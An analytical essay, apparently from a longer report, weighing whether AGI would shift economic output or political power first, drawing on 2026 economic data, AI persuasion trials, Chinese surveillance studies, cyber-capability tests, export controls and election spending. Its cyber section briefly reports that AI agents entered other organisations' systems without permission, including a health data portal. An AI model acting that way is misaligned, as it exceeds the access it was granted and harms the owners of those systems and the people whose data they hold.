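Ding (2021), the Oxford thesis behind Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, compared two ways a new technology could make one country the economic leader. In the standard account, a country dominates innovation in a new, fast-growing industry and collects monopoly profits from it. In Ding's account, a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy more thoroughly than its rivals do. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he said that technologies have an effect only when they reach the people who could use them, and that nearly every industry could use a technology such as electricity.

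Ding's cases are the three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain became the most productive economy. Ding emphasises how widely British industry adopted iron machinery and how many mechanics could build and repair it, whereas the standard account attributes much of Britain's success to cotton textiles. In the second, during the decades before 1914, Germany led the world in new chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Ding explains this by the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing.

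The third revolution is a useful case because the expected change in leadership never happened. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did lead in many of these products, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and the United States stayed ahead. Ding concludes from the three cases that diffusion explains economic leadership better than monopoly does, and that the decisive advantage is usually a broad supply of ordinary engineers.

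Including Japan's failure helps, because a study of successes alone can't show whether other countries did the same things and failed. But three cases are still very few. If each had an even chance of fitting the theory by luck, all three would fit one time in eight. Ding also had to decide which technology counted as general-purpose in each period, and a historian who chose differently might reach a different conclusion.

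His question is also narrower than his book's title suggests. He told ECIPE (2025), a European trade policy think tank, that he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. He supposes that technology drove Britain's rise and asks how it made the country the economic leader. Because he studied only how technology leads to power through productivity, his cases can't show that economic change generally comes before political change.

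Industrialisation changed Britain's economic output before it changed its power. Industry gave Britain the money and weapons to impose its terms on places where the East India Company had once had to apologise. In the war with China that began in 1839, British steamships could sail up rivers and attack ports that had been hard to reach. But industry enlarged a lead in power that had partly come from other sources. Britain already had an empire before the war, and had gained control of Bengal after a battle in 1757, before factories had much effect on its economy.

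### Which case would AGI resemble?

All these technologies needed people. Factory owners had to hire mechanics, by 1945 the British army needed a corps of 158,000 to maintain its equipment, and the generals who used railways needed more soldiers than before. Industrialisation and mass armies therefore tended to increase the leverage of ordinary people, even when rulers didn't intend it. If labour could be copied, AGI would reduce that leverage, and none of the cases here is a precedent for that.

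Copied labour would also weaken Ding's explanation of slow diffusion. Russia lacked electricians, and training a generation of them took decades. A country with AGI and enough chips could instead run copies of an AI electrical engineer, which could also redesign the factory. The advantage would shift from countries with many engineers to countries with many chips and power stations, and a follower that could buy or build those might catch up faster than Russia did.

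But a shortage of skill was only one cause of delay. The American captains who resisted radio understood it well enough to see that it would reduce their authority. Managers, doctors and civil servants could resist AGI for the same reason, and running more copies of it would not change their minds. A ruler who wants control over those people has a stronger motive to overcome their resistance than a ministry that only wants to save money. This is a reason to expect AI to spread faster through a police force than through a hospital, at least in a dictatorship.

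AGI would have many uses, which might follow different precedents. Software for breaking into an enemy's computers could follow the precedent of the atomic bomb, since a few teams could develop and use it without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Automating factories and offices would be more like electrification, with years of rebuilding before productivity rose. Automated firms that could build their own machines might repeat the Industrial Revolution much faster, with output rising first and power shifting afterward.

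The order would then depend largely on the price of each copy of AGI and on whether robots were ready. If the first copies were as expensive as Kokotajlo imagines, almost the only buyers would be governments and a few companies, which could use AGI for spying, planning and persuasion for years before it affected GDP. If copies were cheap from the start and robots were ready, businesses could adopt AGI at the same time as governments, and Christiano's visible boom would be more likely to come first. If AGI were cheap but confined to computers, the result would be somewhere in between, since it could quickly take over desk work in companies and governments but could not replace soldiers or builders.

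## The economic record so far

Today's AI systems fall well short of AGI, so their record can show which changes come first but not how large AGI's effects would be. In the task model, most of the gain from automation comes when the last tasks are automated, so an economy heading for a boom could look for years much like one that will never boom. Most of the good data come from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

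### Output and data centres

American real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent between July and September 2026, according to official figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This was up from 2.2 per cent in the previous quarter and was the fastest pace in three years. But an annual rate assumes that the quarter's pace continues for a whole year, and the economy grew by about 1.1 per cent over the three months. Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the annual rate was only 0.2 per cent at the end of 2025. Growth over the four quarters to September 2026 was about 2.2 per cent, close to the usual American rate.

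The 4.3 per cent may also change. BEA first estimated 3.4 per cent, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the upward revision came largely from new figures for software prices. If statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more output.

The research firm Capital Economics expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and similar companies to spend about $800 billion on AI in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. But much of the equipment is imported, and GDP counts only domestic production. When an American company imports a server for $30,000, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so the purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged.

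This helps explain why estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ so much. The Harvard economist Jason Furman found that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4 per cent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). The 92 per cent figure includes imported equipment. Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added only about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025.

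In the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) combined spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers and adjusted for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Imports cancelled much of the gain in quarters when companies imported a lot of equipment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out building data centres and power stations, which employs local workers.

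The boom also affects output indirectly. American share prices have almost doubled in three years, and richer households have spent some of their gains. But AI projects compete with other businesses for builders and equipment. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* points out that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

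It also reports that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter. In the growth models, a boom depended heavily on AI workers becoming cheaper to set up. Soto and colleagues found that computing on leading chips has become much cheaper, but that memory is now a constraint. Two Korean companies make about 70 per cent of one main type of memory. The price of AI workers may therefore not fall smoothly, because trying to build them quickly makes some of the parts more expensive.

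The spending is also concentrated. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) found that the largest firms that were optimistic about AI accounted for all the growth in capital and research spending among publicly traded American companies. If AI workers become valuable, these firms will own many of the machines that run them.

The boom could still stall. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) describes a steep fall in technology shares in November and growing doubts about how companies will pay for further projects. Analysts told CBS News that the Democrats' wins in the midterm elections would make data centres slower and more expensive to build. A sharp drop in investment would also cut imports, so GDP might fall by less than investment does.

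### What customers pay for AI

Unlike investment, which reflects what companies expect from AI, the revenue of AI developers reflects what customers will pay for it now. In August and September 2026, Reuters and Axios, both relying on unnamed sources, reported annualised revenue above 65 billion dollars for Anthropic and near 70 billion for OpenAI. These figures project recent sales over a full year and do not come from audited accounts.

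The two companies' revenues total about 135 billion dollars, or about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which ColoradoBiz puts at 31 trillion dollars a year. Their direct contribution to American output is smaller, because some customers are abroad and much of the money goes to chips and other supplies. But a customer who pays 20 dollars for an answer may save 200 dollars' worth of work, and that saving doesn't appear in the developer's revenue.

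An economist at Capital Economics told CBS News that major AI companies would need about 2 trillion dollars of revenue by the early 2030s to justify the current level of investment if it continued, and called this very unlikely. That is about 15 times the two companies' combined revenue, which would have to double every year for about four years to reach it. Such growth would be remarkable for companies of this size, but it would not require explosive growth in the rest of the economy, since 2 trillion dollars is about 6 per cent of current GDP.

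### Productivity and the labour share

Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody uses it, so economists look for the gains from using AI in labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American productivity was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

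That is a real improvement, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic, so the average is weak evidence about AI's effect. Soto and colleagues tried a more direct test by sorting industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady. If AI were already raising productivity a lot, the gap in growth between the most exposed industries and the rest should have widened after companies began using it.

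The labour share has fallen, which is the direction that models of AGI predict. Workers received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The series covers businesses outside farming, so it isn't directly comparable with the two-thirds share in textbook models. Inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent over the year, less than half as fast as productivity.

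Imas expected AI to affect wages before employment, and this is roughly what such an effect would look like. But the labour share began falling around 2000, long before companies had AI that could write or program. Inflation has also reduced the buying power of pay, with prices rising 3.8 per cent in the year to October. The low labour share is worrying for workers' leverage whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence that AI is already reducing that leverage.

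### From writing code to selling software

Programming is the best place to look for early gains, because programmers adopted AI quickly and their tools record what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double productivity, measured by pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting it.

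The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

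Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and wanted them to experiment.

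The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Most of the gain did not come from working more days. But longer programs aren't necessarily more useful, and the study did not measure what the additional code was worth to customers.

The extra code also had to go through review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company automated much of the checking in response. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Human reviewers commented on 21 per cent of pull requests, down from about 39 per cent, so a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

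This resembles the verification bottleneck that Catalini, Hui and Wu described, and the company eased it within months by relying less on people. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so the decision may have been sensible. But it also weakened human control over the company's software while the measured gain was still modest. A ministry that automated its casework might face the same choice between waiting for human reviewers and letting machines approve decisions.

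Across the wider software market, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Design, testing and approval can each delay the release of code, and people have limited time for new apps. Download counts also exclude programs that companies write for their own use, which could save a lot of labour.

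### Which firms use AI, and what they gain

Surveys give different figures for AI use, partly because some count workers and others count firms. *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and the share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A worker who occasionally uses a chatbot counts in the first survey even if their employer would answer no in the second. The Census figure also gives a small shop the same weight as a bank with 100,000 employees, although larger firms are more likely to use AI.

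If the share of American firms using AI at all rises by half a percentage point a month, it will take almost five years to reach half. Adoption often speeds up after a slow start, so this could happen sooner. But a firm can use AI to draft a few letters without reorganising around it, and Soto and colleagues note that use appears shallow even where many firms report it.

The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above 1 billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 per cent. This is discouraging for anyone who expects quick gains, but earnings are a poor measure of productivity. If every accounting firm halves its costs and competition forces them to halve their prices, customers gain but the firms' profits may not change.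 A yes-or-no question also can't show whether the firms that already reported an effect are gaining more.

### Young workers and everyone else

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. New claims for unemployment benefits are at a 57-year low, and layoffs barely changed in September. The clearest warning concerns people starting their careers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement".

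The two findings are compatible. Companies can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off, and Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI has affected young workers mainly through slower hiring. Beginners are also a small part of the workforce, so even a large drop in their employment would hardly change the national figures.

It is harder to establish that AI caused the drop. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and employers who find it difficult to train beginners remotely might hire fewer of them whether or not they use AI. Higher interest rates could also have hit technology companies harder than others. Comparing jobs that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI would help test the remote-work explanation. If young workers lost ground equally in all of them, AI would be a less likely cause.

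At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains from AI were similar at most levels of seniority, which gives some reason to doubt that AI helps only experienced people. But an employer can leave a beginner's job unfilled even if AI would have made a new hire more productive. If many employers do this, they may later run short of experienced people who can judge a machine's work, which would make the review problem worse.

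### Early delay or lasting limit?

One explanation for the gap between faster coding and slow growth is that firms are still learning to use AI. In He and colleagues' study of one company, developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, but had almost doubled after nine months of use. The gain was about 44 per cent in codebases created since 2022 and 12 per cent, not clearly different from zero, in older ones. Old software may need rebuilding before AI helps much with it, just as owners had to redesign factories before electric motors saved much labour.

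The other explanation is that the remaining tasks will keep limiting output however long firms practise. Coding rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, which looks like this kind of limit. So does the lack of extra downloads, since training staff at a software company doesn't give its customers more time to use software.

Both probably apply, in different places. The company removed the review bottleneck within months because it was able to automate review and free to do so. A hospital that needs a doctor's signature by law has less freedom, and better software tools can't fix a lack of customers. Evidence from programming may therefore make bottlenecks look easier to remove than they are elsewhere.

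Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. Such a gap would be good evidence that AI is raising productivity where it is used, but it would not show which explanation is right. Even if exposed industries became far more productive, total growth could stay slow if customers spent the savings on services such as haircuts and nursing.

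A better test would compare firms by how long they have used AI, and measure finished products and sales per worker instead of lines of code. If the gap between extra code and extra products is only a delay, firms in their fourth year of using AI should turn much more of their extra code into products that people buy than similar firms using the same models in their first year. If the gap is just as large in the fourth year, and pay is rising fastest for the reviewers, doctors and salespeople whose work AI can't replace, the limit will probably last. That would suggest moderate growth until AI could do those jobs too, and the people in them would have more leverage than before.

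## The political and strategic record so far

AI has shifted power if some group can now do things to other people, or decide things without them, that it couldn't before. Much of the political news about AI doesn't show such a shift. Two presidents can discuss AI at a summit without either gaining or losing power. The most reliable evidence comes from experiments, but they measure what AI can do rather than what anyone has done with it.

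### Persuasion trials

Researchers from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation with a partner who tried to raise that rating. The conversation usually lasted about 14 minutes. The partner was either a person or an AI model, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

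The researchers made the contest hard for the AI. They ran a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with the control group | Further points by which AI beat them |
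|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and reading what it would have written in their place. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

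Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with the most factual claims changed minds most, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false, so a careless AI might persuade people about as well as an honest one.

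In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Unlike voters in an election, the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and no rival campaign answered the AI's claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

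Suppose a campaign has such conversations with a tenth of all voters. If each point of agreement became a percentage point of support among them, which is a generous assumption, conversations just before the vote would raise the campaign's share by about 1.3 points, enough to decide a close election. Conversations ten months earlier would raise it by about 0.2 points, which would rarely change the result.

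The bigger change may be the number of conversations a campaign can hold. A tenth of the turnout at an American presidential election is about 15 million people. Talking to each of them for 14 minutes would take 3.5 million hours, which would require about 44,000 canvassers working full time for the last two weeks of the campaign. If copies of an AI did the work instead, the campaign would need only enough chips and voters willing to reply.

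It is unclear who would gain from this. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. But the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for, and so gain influence even if every campaign had equal access. Although the trials show that a powerful tool exists, they don't show that anyone has used it to win power.

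### Surveillance and protest

The best field evidence comes from China in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) matched reports of local unrest with government purchasing contracts and found that after protests in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI.

The economists used changes in the weather to test whether the purchases worked. They couldn't simply compare areas with more and less of the technology, because unrest was a reason for buying it. Weather affects how much people protest, and the police can't control it. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition than in areas that had bought less. By the test of who can do what to whom, this is a real but local shift in power.

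The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers. The spending therefore strengthened both the police and a growing industry, which gave the government two reasons to continue it. This also makes it harder to say whether the change was mainly political or economic.

Another study of China comes closer to testing whether rulers who need people less also treat them worse. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu (2021) compared counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. After introducing them, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its most determined opponents doesn't have to win everyone's goodwill with public goods. The result fits the fear that people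 who lose leverage also lose benefits, and it happened without AGI or mass unemployment.

Surveillance still has limits. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of these restrictions within weeks. Cameras can identify protesters, but police have to arrest them, and a crowd can be too large to arrest.

Later work suggests that the technology spreads to governments that want it for control. Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import Chinese facial-recognition AI, particularly in years of unrest. Language models could extend surveillance from faces to what people write. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies after their users asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for monitoring social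 media. The requests show interest in such systems, but not whether anyone built them or how well they work.

### Cyber capability

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete without help, based on how long they would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI isn't sure whether they mark a new trend.

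Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes tests on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Both models started with access to the network, so the tests didn't measure how often they could have broken in from outside.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety rules. Seven months earlier, it had for the first time treated a model as "High", the level below. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI set these levels and judged its own model against them, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. Also in 2026, AI agents from leading companies entered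 other organisations' systems without permission. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, these systems included an Australian government health data portal.

No state has become dominant through these abilities, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. But OpenAI, a private company, has chosen who may use a capability that governments consider important for national security. Arms manufacturers usually need a government's permission to sell their products. If OpenAI can make such choices without permission, it has already gained some power, even if nobody ever uses Astra in an attack.

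### Chips and export controls

The strongest government measures so far concern chips. The US Commerce Department's export agency, BIS, says its October 2022 controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips that are critical for military advantage. But Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

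On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such customers. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for some American companies.

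If each chip did the work of one person, as Cunningham assumes, 750 chips would do the work of a fairly small company. But the limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a customer might stay below it by renting from many unconnected data centres.

Even perfect enforcement might not set China back far. If China lost the quarter of its computing that it rents, but its total capacity was doubling every year, it would be back at its old level in about five months. That delay, like a four-month lead, would matter little unless AI research were accelerating or the delay determined who got an important weapon first.

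The controls are still an exercise of power, because an American agency can influence whom a data centre in Malaysia serves. That power came from the position American companies held in the chip industry before AGI was close, and AI has made it more valuable. China has a similar hold over some minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. American policy could also change again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested Chinese customers might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them.

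### Agreements and regulation

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The Chinese statement calls them the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

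Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the channel, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

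Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, without announcing a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said more generally that the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

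A binding version of Bessent's promise would matter a great deal, because a human officer can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. But compliance would be hard to check. An army could keep an officer in the room who approved whatever the machine proposed, much as the human reviewers at one software company now approve most code without comment. So far, the talks are mainly evidence that governments are paying attention. They could still prevent a war if a government used them to explain that an attack by its AI had been an accident.

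Trump signed an accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so they have given up very little. The accord would matter more if an auditor delayed a release that a company wanted to make.

The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test models, order their withdrawal from the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of 70 billion dollars could be fined at most 2.1 billion. It could probably afford that, so the power to remove a model from a large market may matter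 more. Even governments that can legally restrain AI companies are hesitating over how much to do so. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027 or later.

### Money in the 2026 American elections

Two networks of political committees with money from the AI industry tried to influence the midterm elections of 3 November. Leading the Future wants light national regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the money raised by Public First's main committee.

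According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These win totals are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

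Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent 8 million dollars against him, but Public First spent 15 million supporting him, so the side with more AI money lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent over 4 million dollars on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

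The networks seem to have noticed that voters disliked their cause, or at least their industry. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks spent 50.7 million dollars on primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending on contested races in the general election. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

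Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several used anger about data centres in their campaigns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists the new governor of Texas and the winner of Ohio's Senate race among those who did. Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so we can't infer that AI decided the result. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. But people often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly, and HR NEWS describes earlier polls in which voters did not rank AI among their main concerns.

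The election is therefore better evidence that voters still have leverage than that AI companies have taken it. People who dislike data centres can elect politicians who may block them, which is the kind of bottleneck Cowen expected. Rich industries also spent money to influence elections long before AI. The cryptocurrency industry's main committee spent $166 million in the same elections, more than both AI networks combined.

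The companies could afford to spend much more, however. The largest technology companies are expected to invest about $800 billion in AI this year, which means they invest as much every 77 minutes as the two networks spent on the whole election. A law can be worth far more to an AI company than a seat in Congress costs. If the industry gets a national law that overrides stricter state rules, despite losing so many contested races, that would be better evidence of its power than the number of its candidates who won.

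### Comparing the pace with output

AI's economic abilities are improving at least as quickly as its strategic ones. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every 4.2 months, according to Help Net Security, compared with 4.7 months for hacking tasks. Neither improvement has so far had an effect on the same scale. American output grew by about 2.2 per cent in the year to September 2026, while the hacking tasks that AI can complete were getting almost six times longer each year. Comparing those two growth rates can't show whether AI is transforming power faster than the economy, because task length measures what AI is able to do rather than the results of its use.

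Political institutions have not consistently moved faster than businesses either. BIS released its November rule three days before it was due to take effect, but the rule was meant to close a gap in controls introduced four years earlier. In the Chinese evidence, governments bought facial recognition soon after unrest. This fits the idea that rulers adopt AI quickly when they feel threatened, though those rulers had money available and did not need voters' approval.

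The political record may also look more eventful than it is because summits, elections and break-ins happen on particular days and make the news, while productivity gains build up gradually and are easier to miss. American productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than it did between 2007 and 2019. In an economy of 31 trillion dollars, that adds over 200 billion dollars of output each year, on top of the gains from earlier years. AI may or may not have contributed to this increase, which is more than a thousand times what the two AI networks spent on the elections.

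Gradual losses of power are just as easy to miss. No coup or summit marked the change in the Chinese counties that arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods, and a researcher needed years of local records to find it. Anyone looking for early political effects of AI should therefore check police budgets and public services as well as the news.

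## What experts and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most detailed survey of expectations about AI and growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours, and the institute paid the experts $100 an hour. Only about 3 per cent of the experts it contacted finished, so those who did may not be representative.

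### Growth under slow and rapid progress

Each person forecast American growth under three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all the programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. The rapid scenario is close to AGI in the full sense, which includes physical work, but it covers most tasks rather than all of them.

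On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly growth between 2045 and 2049. The last column shows the overall forecast, without assuming any scenario.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
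| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The survey also asked about 2025 to 2029, but the AI described in the rapid scenario might arrive only at the end of that period, so the later forecasts are more informative. No group's median forecast comes near explosive growth, but the most optimistic AI experts and economists differ widely. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10 per cent, while a quarter of the economists expected at least 4.5 per cent.

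### Why the gap surprised Cunningham

Cunningham was struck by how little the experts expected rapid AI progress to add to economic growth. He estimates the difference from slow progress at about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 45 per cent larger after 25 years. He considers the rapid scenario close to his own definition of AGI, and that scenario describes 2030, with another 20 years of progress to follow.

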